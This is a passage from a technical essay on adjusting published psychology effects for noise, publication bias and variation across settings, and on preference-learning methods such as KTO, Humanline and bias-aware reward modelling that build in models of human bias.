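The shrunk estimate of 0.25 has its own uncertainty, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the effect were the same everywhere, its 95% interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.53. But a developer wants to know how large the effect will be among the system's users, and the true effect may vary from one setting to another. If its standard deviation across settings is 0.15, the two sources of uncertainty combine like this:

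√(0.14² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21

The 95% prediction interval is 0.25 plus or minus 1.96 times that, or about −0.15 to 0.65. The effect among the developer's users could be larger than the published one or slightly negative.

This calculation treats the published 0.50 as an estimate of the average across settings. If it came from a single laboratory, that laboratory may have been unusual, so the estimate should be shrunk further. The centre then falls to about 0.20, and the interval runs from −0.23 to 0.62.

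One study can't show how much an effect varies, so the 0.15 has to come from elsewhere. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (2025) says this choice needs an especially good justification when data are scarce. In *Many Labs 2*, the standard deviation was around 0.10 for most of the effects that varied noticeably, but every site used the same materials. Pawel and Held chose a value equivalent to about 0.16 in d, and found that larger values gave better forecasts for psychology and social science. Chatbot users differ from laboratory participants in both task and background, so 0.15 may be too low for them.

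Replication Index illustrates how much the setting can matter. Schimmack looked at 36 findings with very strong original evidence (z above 6) and had two language models score how closely each replication matched the original. Of the 24 close replications, 21 succeeded, compared with 6 of the 12 others. One of the three close replications that failed concerned plumbing firms that chose names beginning with "A" or a number to come first in the Yellow Pages. By 2020 customers were searching on Google, and the advantage had gone.

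Shrinking the original estimate and allowing for variation between settings together make a large difference to forecasts. Pawel and Held tested these adjustments on 143 replications from four projects. In psychology and social science, 95% prediction intervals based on the original estimate alone contained only 67% to 70% of the replication results. With both adjustments, they contained 88% to 95%.

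### Correct for the studies nobody published

Those wider intervals were still centred on effects that were too large. For the 73 psychology studies, Pawel and Held's best method predicted 46 significant replications, but there were only 24. It did much better in experimental philosophy, where it predicted 24 out of 31 and there were 23. Published effects in philosophy had hardly been inflated, since the average r fell only from 0.39 to 0.34 on replication, while in psychology it roughly halved.

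Shrinkage corrects for noise but only partly offsets publication bias. In the earlier example, ten teams studied a true effect of 0.20, and journals published only the results of 0.45 and 0.50. Shrinking the average of those two results with the same prior gives 0.32, still well above the true effect. If 20 published studies had the same average, the estimate would be 0.45, because shrinkage weakens as studies accumulate. Adding studies doesn't reduce the bias when journals select them all in the same way.

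A selection model tries to reconstruct the filter. It assumes a rule for which results reach print, calculates what the published record would look like for each possible true effect, and picks the effect that best matches the actual record. The simplest rule is that journals publish only significant results in the expected direction. With 50 people per group, that rule gives:

| True effect (d) | Chance of publication | Average published effect |
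|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 52% | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 98% | 0.81 |

The model's correction amounts to finding the published average on the right side of the table and taking the corresponding true effect from the left. An average of 0.81 needs almost no correction, but an average of 0.50 suggests a true effect of only 0.20.

The table also shows why the method works poorly with small literatures. True effects of 0 and 0.20 produce published averages that differ by only 0.03, so it would take dozens of studies to distinguish them. For the two published studies above, which average 0.475, the selection model estimates a true effect of about 0.06, which is too low, while the earlier shrinkage estimate was too high.

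The assumed selection rule may also be wrong. Researchers who measure several outcomes and report the best one change the estimates themselves as well as which studies get published, and a model that accounts only for the significance threshold will miss this. Schimmack's z-curve, a selection model, shows how far a correction can fall short. He applied it to 222 significant results that the 2015 psychology project and SCORE had tried to replicate. It predicted that 68% would be significant again in exact repeats with the same sample sizes. About 42% were significant in the actual replications, although many of these had larger samples.

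Schimmack's explanation is that the true effects were smaller in the replications than in the originals. His model also implies that at most 6% of the original results were false positives, or 26% at the upper end of its confidence interval. If so, most of the failed replications tested real effects that were smaller than published, and it would be wrong to call those effects false. But the model overestimated the replication rate, so 6% is probably too low.

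A flat discount, such as halving every published effect, would be simpler but would miss how widely the gap between original and replication effects varies. In *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects*, Heyard and Held (2025) compared 87 pairs of studies in psychology and economics. The original effect exceeded the replication by 0.21 on average, on a scale close to r. For a new pair, the 95% prediction interval for the gap ran from −0.08 to 0.5, so a published effect of 0.40 might be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.48 on replication. The gap was larger when the original study was less precise, which is what publication bias would produce.

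### Add the replications, and make them large enough

A good replication does more than any of these corrections, particularly if the researchers committed themselves to reporting the result whatever it was. To combine it with the rest, weight each source by 1 divided by its squared standard error, using the standard deviation for the prior. In the example, the prior has a weight of 25, the original study 25 and the replication of 200 people per group 100:

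(25 × 0 + 25 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.10) / 150 = 0.15

A developer who suspects that publication bias has made the original study worthless can leave it out, which lowers the estimate to 0.08. The estimates with and without the original differ less than the estimates from different priors did when the original was the only evidence. If the variation between settings is 0.15, the prediction interval for a new setting, around the estimate of 0.15, runs from about −0.18 to 0.48. More replications in the same setting would narrow this interval only a little, because most of its width comes from variation between settings.

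The developer may therefore need to test the effect on the system's own users, and the number needed depends on the effect size the developer expects. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a test needs about 59 people per group if r is 0.25, the median in SCORE's original studies, and about 389 per group if r is 0.10, the median in the replications. With 59 people per group, the test would have only a 19% chance of detecting an r of 0.10.

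### Forecasts for findings that nobody has repeated

Many findings have never been tested in a replication. Researchers have asked people to predict whether a study will replicate, sometimes through prediction markets, where participants trade contracts that pay out if it does. A price of 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a 70% chance of replication.

SCORE collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers in two ways. Replication Markets used surveys and trading, and repliCATS had small groups discuss each claim before giving estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the forecasts with 37 replications. The markets were right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, either method would rate the claim that replicated higher about 76% of the time. The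 Center for Open Science quotes success rates of 76% and 78%, but those come from the best-performing way of scoring each method. With 37 replications, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

The forecasts closest to what AI developers need are less encouraging. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to predict whether classic findings in social psychology and decision-making would replicate. The market's forecasts were right for 18 of the 28 findings, or 64%. Predicting that every finding would replicate would have been right for 16. The market forecast a replication rate of 70%, but the actual rate was 57%. Forecasters in earlier markets also overestimated the rate, by 14 percentage points on average, so a developer could reasonably read a forecast of 70% as nearer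 56%.

The original p-value alone can provide much of this skill. In the data from those earlier markets, 74% of findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those with a p-value between 0.005 and 0.05. The study with d = 0.50 and a standard error of 0.20 has a p-value of about 0.012, which puts it in the weaker group. Information about the strength of the evidence also helps non-experts. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology were right 59% of the time from a description of the finding, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

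Prediction markets sometimes add information missing from the statistics. Among 21 studies published in *Nature* and *Science*, every finding that replicated had a higher market price than every finding that didn't, while Pawel and Held's statistical forecasts barely distinguished the two groups. In experimental economics, the markets did no better than the statistical forecasts.

Automated forecasts would be the most useful to a developer with hundreds of findings to check. SCORE's three machine systems could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't, as Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report. The Center for Open Science then ran a public contest in three rounds. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.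 Forecasting 50% for everything scores 0.25, and lower is better. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives these figures:

| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of top-rated fifth minus bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

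The models have improved since the first round. In the third, 61% of the claims they rated most likely to replicate did so, compared with 29% of those they rated least likely. But their most confident forecasts were too confident. The third round also drew on research about health behaviour, whereas the first two used claims from SCORE, so its results may show how much accuracy falls when the subject changes. The organisers' target, set in the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, is for models to score consistently below 0.20. Combining people and machines may help. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti and colleagues (2026) found that markets in which people and algorithms both traded usually matched or beat markets of algorithms alone.

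Results from the SCORE programme suggest that no single score can summarise a claim's credibility, although Adam Russell, who conceived the programme, wanted something like a credit score for science, according to The New York Times (2026). *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* compares three tests of a claim: collecting new data, repeating the original analysis on the original data, and analysing those data in other reasonable ways. The correlations between the three were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, though the way SCORE picked papers probably distorted one of them. Forecasts of replication had a median correlation of 0.23 with actual replication. Other possible signs of credibility had a median correlation of 0.08 with the three tests, ignoring its direction. So a developer who confirms that a paper's analysis is correct has learned little about whether the effect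 will appear in new data, and needs to record the two separately.

### Which finding to test first

Forecasts are too weak to replace replication, but they can help decide where to spend money on it. Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding What to Replicate*, propose a simple rule:

replication value = value of knowing × uncertainty

Uncertainty, U, runs from 0, when researchers are sure that a claim is true or sure that it is false, to 1, when the two are equally likely. If a claim is worth V once it is certain, it is worth V × (1 − U) now, and removing the uncertainty would add V × U. When students reproduce an effect in class every year, U is close to 0, so nobody needs another replication, however important the effect is.

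Isager and colleagues leave open how to measure value. For an AI system, a natural measure is how much its behaviour would change if the finding were wrong. The table applies this to an investment program, with invented numbers:

| Finding the program relies on | Change in recommended share of stocks if it is wrong | Chance that it holds | Uncertainty | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most clients are loss averse at these stakes | 20 points | 50% | 1.0 | 20 |
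| Describing a plan in terms of losses changes choices | 10 points | 95% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Clients judge worse after a task that needs self-control | 2 points | 40% | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Loss aversion ranks first by a wide margin. Framing affects the recommendation more than tiredness does, but it ranks last because there is little doubt about its direction. Its size is less certain, so a program that relied on the size would need a separate row for it.

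The developer can fill in the second column without new experiments by running the program with the effect set to each end of its prediction interval. If the program makes the same recommendation at −0.15 and at 0.65, the developer can put off further work on the finding.

The rule ranks findings but can't show that one is twice as urgent as another, because no study removes all the uncertainty. If one replication costs as much as two others combined and all three have the same replication value, the money is better spent on the two cheaper ones. A study also has to test what is in doubt. Repeating a classic loss aversion experiment with students would reveal little about clients with retirement savings. For the first row of the table, the developer would learn more by offering the program's own clients a series of bets at realistic stakes.

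## Preference-learning methods that build in a model of bias

Before testing a finding about bias, a developer should ask whether the system would work any differently if the finding were false. Four preference-learning methods are good examples because each builds in a specific claim from psychology. Two of them, KTO and Humanline, seem to owe their performance mostly to something else. In the other two, the claim changes what the system infers about people, but the published tests don't involve people whose real preferences were known.

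### Inferring what someone wants when they give in to temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that allows for false beliefs and temptation when it infers preferences. It starts with a large set of possible people, each with their own values for the options, beliefs about the world, rate of random error, and strength of discounting, k. Some don't discount the future. "Naive" people discount it but expect their future selves to stick to today's plan, while "sophisticated" people foresee that they will give in to temptation. The program calculates how likely each possible person would have been to act as the observed person did, and gives more weight to those with a higher likelihood.

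The psychological claim it uses is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward d steps away is divided by 1 + kd. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so a person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 comes.

In the main example, Alice is looking for somewhere to eat. She ignores the nearer of two identical donut shops and takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café. Just before she gets there, she goes into the second donut shop. If she wanted a donut, she could have gone to the nearer shop, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

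Some invented numbers show how discounting explains this. Suppose a donut is worth 5 to Alice when she gets it, and the café meal is worth 11, which she enjoys one step after arriving. The donut shops are 5 and 6 steps away and the café is 8. With k = 1, the values are:

| Where Alice is | Nearer donut shop | Second donut shop | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 11/10 = 1.10 |
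| One step from the second donut shop | Behind her | 5/2 = 2.50 | 11/5 = 2.20 |

The program has to work backward from her route to her values. If a donut is worth 5, the café meal must be worth more than 8.3, or she would have gone to the nearer donut shop. It must also be worth less than 12.5, or she would have walked past the second one. Random error makes both limits approximate. So Alice values the café meal more than the donut she ate. A program that modeled people as choosing well apart from random error would have to treat her route as a mistake.

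Evans and colleagues also describe Beth, a sophisticated person with the same tastes, who takes a longer route that avoids the second donut shop. In another version, Beth's route passes a noodle shop that is closed. She may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The program keeps both explanations and weighs them against each other.

This inference depends partly on the strength of discounting. If discounting were much weaker, with k = 0.2, the same reasoning would put the value of Alice's meal between 7.0 and 7.5. She would still prefer the café, but her values would have to fall in a very narrow range for her to behave as she did. The program would therefore give more weight to other explanations, such as that she didn't know about the nearer shop. Nobody has to specify the strength of discounting in advance, because the program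 treats k as unknown.

Evans and colleagues gave every strength within a range the same starting weight. Published estimates could provide a better starting point. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, combined 81 estimates of a related quantity, the factor by which people mark down all future rewards compared with present ones. A factor of 1 means no present bias. The average was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards, such as food and effort. After a correction for selective reporting, the average for money rose to 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 0.92. Given a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, a person with a factor of 0.87 values the $110 at $95.70 and takes the $100. A person with a factor of 0.92 values it at $101.20 and waits.

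Present bias therefore looks real on average, but it varies a lot. Of the estimates for money, 57% showed significant present bias, 36% showed no significant bias, and 7% showed the opposite. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) analyzed 220 estimates from a single experimental method and also found present bias on average, with large differences between studies.

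Individuals differ too. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* gave 13,629 people in 61 countries hypothetical choices about money. Present bias appeared in every country, but only a minority of participants showed it. The most common inconsistency, treating delayed gains differently from delayed losses, appeared in 40%. A program that assumed everyone was present-biased would often be wrong, so including people who don't discount was sensible.

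The test of accuracy is the weaker part of the work. Evans and colleagues had no independent record of anyone's preferences, so they compared the program with human observers. In one test, someone chose the donut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 observers agreed, with a reported margin of 7 points, which includes an even split. In another test, 120 observers rated temptation the best explanation of a route like Alice's, after seeing earlier evidence that she liked the café.

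These results show that the program's inferences from behaviour roughly match those of human observers. But observers could share a mistaken theory of temptation, and a program that matched them would then be wrong too. Evans and colleagues name a better standard of comparison as a priority for further work.

### KTO: prospect theory without loss aversion

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, brought prospect theory into the training of chatbots. The letters stand for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. Most training methods need people to compare pairs of answers, but KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, which is cheaper to collect. It works like this:

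1. Keep a frozen copy of the model from before training. For each labelled answer, divide the probability that the new model gives it by the probability that the frozen copy gives it, and take the logarithm. The result, r, is positive if training has made the answer more likely.
2. Estimate a reference point, z, which is the average of r across the answers the new model might give. As a shortcut, the program matches prompts with answers to other prompts, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero.
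3. Turn each r into a value with the logistic function:

   good answer: v = λ_D × logistic(c(r − z))

   bad answer: v = λ_U × logistic(c(z − r))

4. Adjust the model to raise the average value, then repeat.

The number c (β in the paper) sets how quickly the curve flattens and is usually 0.1. If r is 15 and z is 5, a good answer has a value of 0.73 and a bad one 0.27. Training makes the good answer even more likely and the bad one less likely, but with diminishing returns.

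The reference point and the diminishing sensitivity on either side of it come directly from prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced Kahneman and Tversky's original curve because its exponent made training numerically unstable.

The third ingredient, loss aversion, would have to come from the weights on good answers (λ_D) and bad answers (λ_U). If λ_U were twice λ_D, avoiding a bad answer would matter twice as much as producing a good one. But both weights are 1 by default, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call "loss-neutral". When the data contain more of one kind of answer, they recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, which can slightly favor producing good answers over avoiding bad ones. They add that bad answers may deserve more weight when the aim is to prevent harm, such as toxic language.

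They also changed the parts one at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult tasks.

| Version of KTO | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Good answers weigh half as much | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Good answers weigh twice as much | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| No reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
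| Curve that is steeper for losses | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |

Halving the weight on good answers makes bad answers count twice as much as good ones, close to the classic λ of 2.25, and this lowered both scores. Doubling the weight on good answers lowered them too, so the results support balanced weights more than they count against loss aversion in particular. On a coding test, both changes raised the score slightly, from 30.9 to about 32. The comparison has no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise.

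The steeper curve, which comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs of answers, is a second, less direct test of loss aversion. On this curve, falling one unit below the reference point lowers value about 1.6 times as much as rising one unit above it raises value. Switching to this curve lowered scores by 11 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH. But the curve also doesn't flatten out for large losses, which could explain the drop just as well.

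These results aren't evidence about whether people are loss averse. The correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on how anyone feels about losses, and the training labels in these comparisons were synthetic, so no human rater's loss aversion could have affected them directly. The weights don't quite represent loss aversion either. If training makes a good answer less likely than the reference point, prospect theory would treat that as a loss, but KTO still applies the weight for good answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues think people almost certainly judge text differently from bets.

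The curve seems to matter most, at least on BBH, and diminishing sensitivity is one of the better-supported parts of prospect theory. But the curve may help for a reason unrelated to psychology. With a logistic curve, an example's influence on training is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its value before weighting. That is 0.25 at the reference point and 0.007 when c(r − z) is 5 or −5. If an answer labelled good remains very unlikely despite training, someone may have mislabelled it, and the curve limits the damage, whereas a straight line would give it as much influence as any other example. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this as one reason for KTO's success.

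They also claim more broadly that DPO and other methods work partly because they reflect human biases. They call such methods "human-aware losses" ("loss" here means the quantity that training minimises). To qualify, a method needs a reference point and a value that never falls as the reward rises. It doesn't need loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity, so it can qualify without resembling any bias that psychologists have measured.

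Developers still have good reasons to use KTO. Human judges preferred a KTO-trained model's answers to a dataset's reference answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for a DPO-trained model. But developers would not need to change KTO's default settings if new research showed that the average λ is 1.31, or 1.

### Humanline and the perception of probability

KTO leaves out another part of prospect theory, the claim that people misjudge probabilities. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *HUMANLINE*, tried to add it. They borrowed the formula from the 1992 version of the theory, in which a probability a feels like:

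a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, people perceive probabilities accurately. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for gains, 0.61, a 1% chance feels like 5.5% and a 90% chance feels like 71%. (The full theory applies the formula to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome.)

Liu and colleagues wanted to explain why chatbots usually learn better when they generate new answers throughout training than when they learn from a fixed collection. They argue that people judge a chatbot by what they think it is likely to produce, and that new answers match this impression better than old ones do. If so, a program could get the same benefit from a fixed collection by using it in a way that imitates human perception. Their method makes two changes to ordinary training:

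- Syncing: every few steps, the program replaces the copy it compares the model with by the model as it was one step earlier.
- Clipping: for each word or word fragment, the program divides the new model's probability by the copy's, and limits the result to between 0.22 and 4.48. If a word has become ten times as likely, the program counts it as 4.48 times.

Before the two changes, models trained on new answers won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained on a fixed collection. The changes closed this gap. In mathematics, a model that received new answers 64 times less often reached the same accuracy, 59.3%. Results were still worse with a fixed collection of answers that the original model was very unlikely to produce.

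It is much less clear that the psychology contributed. The argument begins with γ, but the final method contains neither γ nor any measurement of human perception. Liu and colleagues derive clipping as a limiting case of a procedure based on the formula, then use the clipping limits that performed best. Most of the improvement came from syncing. They justify it by saying that the standard for judging a model changes as the model improves, which is a claim about reference points rather than probability. Clipping was necessary to close the rest of the gap, but developers were already using a form of it to keep training stable.

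The gains in mathematics also suggest a simpler explanation, since a computer can check those answers without knowing how people perceive probability. Liu and colleagues reply that mathematical reasoning still uses human language. A better test would be to run their more general procedure, which keeps γ, once with the human value of γ and once with a value of 1. If the human value produced better chatbots, that would be some evidence that the psychology helps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern found in bets may not carry over to text. Even for bets, researchers disagree about whether the pattern reflects how people perceive probabilities or how hard they find the calculation.

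### Using a language model to spot biased choices

In the method of Horter and colleagues, β = logistic(k(θ − D)), where D is the language model's estimate of the probability of bias. A choice counts for less as D rises. In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so β falls sharply, from 0.95 when D is 0.3 to 0.05 when D is 0.5.

The judging model has to assess the rater's chosen answer as well as the question, because someone with statistical training may get the Linda problem right, and that choice is worth keeping. On a small set of 205 questions, training led to 9.4% correct answers when the judging model scored only whether the question invited bias, and 54.6% when it scored the chosen answer.

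The main experiment used a dataset of about 29,000 cases covering 29 kinds of bias. Each case had one answer that the dataset treated as unbiased and one that it treated as biased. Horter and colleagues used their simulated preferences, three biased for each unbiased one, to train a reward model, and then used the reward model to train a chatbot. Before this training, the chatbot chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Afterwards the results were:

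| Biased labels for each unbiased one | β fixed at 1 | β lowered for suspect choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The 1.8% is what one would expect, because three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer and the chatbot learned to give it. With three biased labels for each unbiased one, the reward model prefers the unbiased answer only if that answer's label has a β more than three times as large as the β of each biased label. If the unbiased label has a β of 0.95 and each biased label has a β of 0.05, the unbiased answer wins by 0.95 to 0.15. If the judging model confuses the two answers, the method discards the good label and keeps the bad ones.

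Performance depends heavily on the judging model's accuracy. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse scores that were systematically backwards. After this correction, the judging model identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time overall. The chatbot's results improved over the fixed-β version by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases where the judging model's accuracy was above 85%, but by at most 1 point for the four where it was below 55%.

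Horter and colleagues also argue that the method tolerates a noisy judge. When they added noise until the judging model was right only 57% of the time, its correct decisions still changed β by more, on average, than its wrong ones did. But they calculated this from the β values without training new chatbots. The four biases that the judge couldn't recognise are better evidence, and the method had almost no effect on them.

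### What simulated raters leave out

These experiments used no human raters. They show that the method can repair data containing a particular kind of error, but not how often real raters make it. Horter and colleagues also chose only questions designed to tempt people into a bias, and most comparisons between chatbot answers probably don't do that.

A model that judges which choices are biased will raise many false alarms when the bias is rare. Suppose that bias explains 50 of 1,000 choices, and that the model is right 82% of the time about biased and unbiased choices alike. It will flag 41 of the biased choices but also 171 of the 950 unbiased ones, so about four in five of the choices it discounts will be unbiased.

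Real raters may also have biases that no one has listed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could change which answers raters prefer. If many raters' preferences shift in the same direction, collecting more ratings won't cancel out the bias. They present this as a hypothesis and propose an audit to test it, though some of the tests would need data that only AI companies have.

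The eight biases in Horter and colleagues' smaller dataset have different kinds of support. Five are errors under the rules of probability and statistics, however people tend to answer: the conjunction fallacy, neglect of base rates, the gambler's fallacy, insensitivity to sample size, and the regression fallacy (inventing a cause when an extreme result is followed by a more ordinary one). Replication still matters for these five because it shows how often people make the mistake.

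The other three need more care. Anchoring and the sunk cost effect have both replicated, but neither is always a mistake. Overconfidence is an error only if someone's confidence exceeds their accuracy, and showing that usually takes more than one answer. The 67.6% figure comes from the larger dataset, which shares only anchoring with the smaller one, so a developer who relied on it would have 28 more records to check.

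How common a bias is can decide whether a choice counts at all. Suppose a rater prefers the mistaken answer about Linda. The fallacy may have misled the rater, or the rater may have noticed the mistake and still preferred that answer because it was better written. Assume that raters who notice the mistake choose that answer 20% of the time and that those who don't always choose it. If 58% of raters fall for the fallacy, as in one experiment with people answering alone, the probability that it explains the choice is:

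0.58 / (0.58 + 0.42 × 0.20) = 0.87

With the settings from the main experiment, β is practically zero, so the judging model discards the choice. If only 10% of people make the error, as happened when they could discuss the problem and earn money for a correct answer, the probability is 0.36 and β is 0.78, so the choice keeps most of its influence. A judging model that relied on the most famous result, in which 85% made the error, would discard the choice in both cases.

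Horter and colleagues point to the long experimental support for these biases. They also answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that mental shortcuts help people because their time is limited, but that a chatbot doesn't need them. If a chatbot learns these shortcuts anyway, its users may accept the resulting mistakes without much questioning.

This argument is convincing for the Linda problem, where most raters would probably want the chatbot to get the probability right even if they got it wrong themselves. It is weaker for sunk costs, where the rater may care about waste. The claim of experimental support fits the datasets better than the method. Every test question involved a named bias, but the formula would not stop a judging model from discounting other choices that it merely rates as irrational. A more cautious developer could let the model discount only choices that logic or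 probability shows to be mistaken. For other choices, the developer could show raters the suspected bias and ask them to choose again.

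## What a wrong model of bias does to inferred preferences

An investment program offers a client a coin toss that pays $150 for heads and costs $100 for tails, and she refuses. She may have a real reason to avoid the risk, such as a bill due next week, or she may be showing ordinary loss aversion, which the program would discount. The program's choice between these explanations depends on how loss averse it assumes people are.

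To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that value is proportional to money, except that a loss counts λ times as much as a gain. To someone with no other reason to refuse, the bet is worth:

½ × 150 − ½ × λ × 100 = 75 − 50λ

The offer is worth −$37.50 to someone with the classic loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25, and +$15 to someone with a λ of 1.2, which is slightly below the lowest average in the meta-analyses. If people follow the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 0.05 per dollar, they refuse the offer 87% of the time when λ is 2.25 and 32% of the time when λ is 1.2.

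Now suppose that 20% of clients have a real reason to refuse, and that those clients refuse 95% of the time. If λ is 2.25, the chance that a client who refuses has a real reason is:

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.867) = 0.215

That is about 22%, so her refusal is hardly evidence of anything. If λ is 1.2, the chance is about 43%.

The gap is large enough to change the advice. If pushing a client into a risk she can't afford is twice as bad as leaving her too cautious, the program should recommend more risk only when the chance that she has a real reason for her caution is below one third. It therefore recommends more risk with a λ of 2.25 but not with a λ of 1.2.

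The program could also treat both values as possible. If it gives them equal weight, people without a real reason refuse 59% of the time on average, and the chance that this client has a real reason is 29%. Her refusal also raises the weight on 2.25 from 50% to 66%, because a refusal is more likely under that value. The program still recommends more risk, but 29% is close enough to the threshold that it should try to find out more first.

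The assumed share of clients with a real reason matters about as much as λ. If it were 10%, the two answers would be 11% and 25%, and if it were 40%, they would be 42% and 66%. Experiments on loss aversion don't measure this share.

### When a small error stays small

Hong and colleagues study how far errors like these can spread. In their setup, a program picks the preferences that make the observed behaviour most likely under its human model. They compare these with the preferences the true model would give from the same data, so any difference comes from the wrong model rather than a shortage of data.

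The model's error is measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero for a perfect model. If the client refuses 87% of the time, the divergence is about 0.002 for a model that predicts 85% and about 0.65 for one that predicts 32%.

Their first theorem, which applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, is discouraging. For any human model, any data and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within that limit but the program still gets their preferences badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred preferences is more than half the largest possible.

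In a version of Hong and colleagues' example, clients choose what share of their savings to hold in stocks, and the program's model is right except about people who want almost none. These people are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose any given share in a tiny range ending at 100%. If the program sees a single choice at 100%, it concludes that the client wants everything in stocks. The range can be so narrow that even these clients hardly ever choose a share within it, so the model is almost perfect on average. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the model has to be wrong at exactly the points where the data lie.

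Their second theorem gives a condition that rules these cases out:

expected squared error in preferences ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model

The condition is strong log-concavity. Roughly, each action must fit one region of possible preferences best and fit steadily worse further away. The constant c measures how quickly the fit declines. When choices reveal little about preferences, c is small and the guarantee is weak. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the typical error can require cutting the model's divergence to a quarter.

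The coin toss meets the condition. Suppose the client has no special reason to refuse, her λ is 2.25, and she refuses such bets 87% of the time. A program that assumes a λ of 1.2 and estimates her extra reluctance in dollars will get $52.50, when the true figure is zero. The error in the estimate is proportional to the error in λ, at $5 for every 0.1.

The condition fails when very different preferences lead to the same action. A client who keeps all her savings in cash may be extremely cautious, or she may be waiting to put everything into a friend's start-up. Someone with a moderate appetite for risk would not keep everything in cash. Two very different preferences therefore fit her behaviour almost equally well, and a small change in the model can switch the program from one to the other. Hong and colleagues give a similar example from a simple navigation task, in which going up is the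 best move if a reward is small or large but not if it is in between.

They also tested the theory in simulations. In one, a simulated person crossed a grid towards a goal and could stop early for a smaller reward, and a program had to infer how much the goal was worth. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping off course, and others undervalued later rewards. In another simulation, the program inferred where a player of the video game Lunar Lander was trying to land. In all the simulations, small errors in the human model went with small errors in the inferred preferences.

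The last experiment used landings by 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a model to imitate these players, then blended it in varying proportions with a model of a near-perfect player. The more the blend resembled the real players, the more accurately the program inferred the landing site.

This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the real problem. Blending moves a model closer to the truth in every respect, whereas a psychologist's revision may correct one bias and leave another untouched. The program also had to infer only one number in all these experiments.

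The guarantee can also be too loose to help. For people who discount the future, Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the model's error from the error in the discount factor, which is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. With the grid experiment's five actions and top reward of 3, mistaking a factor of 0.98 for 0.97 gives a limit of about 500. The largest possible squared error in the goal's value was 9, so this limit rules nothing out. Errors in the simulations were far below the limit, but a developer can't count on that in a new setting.

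### When a small error does not stay small

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a more pessimistic analysis. Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error in preferences by the distance between the numbers that represent them, because two people with weak preferences can be close on that measure and still want opposite things. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two sets of preferences rank every possible course of action in the same order.

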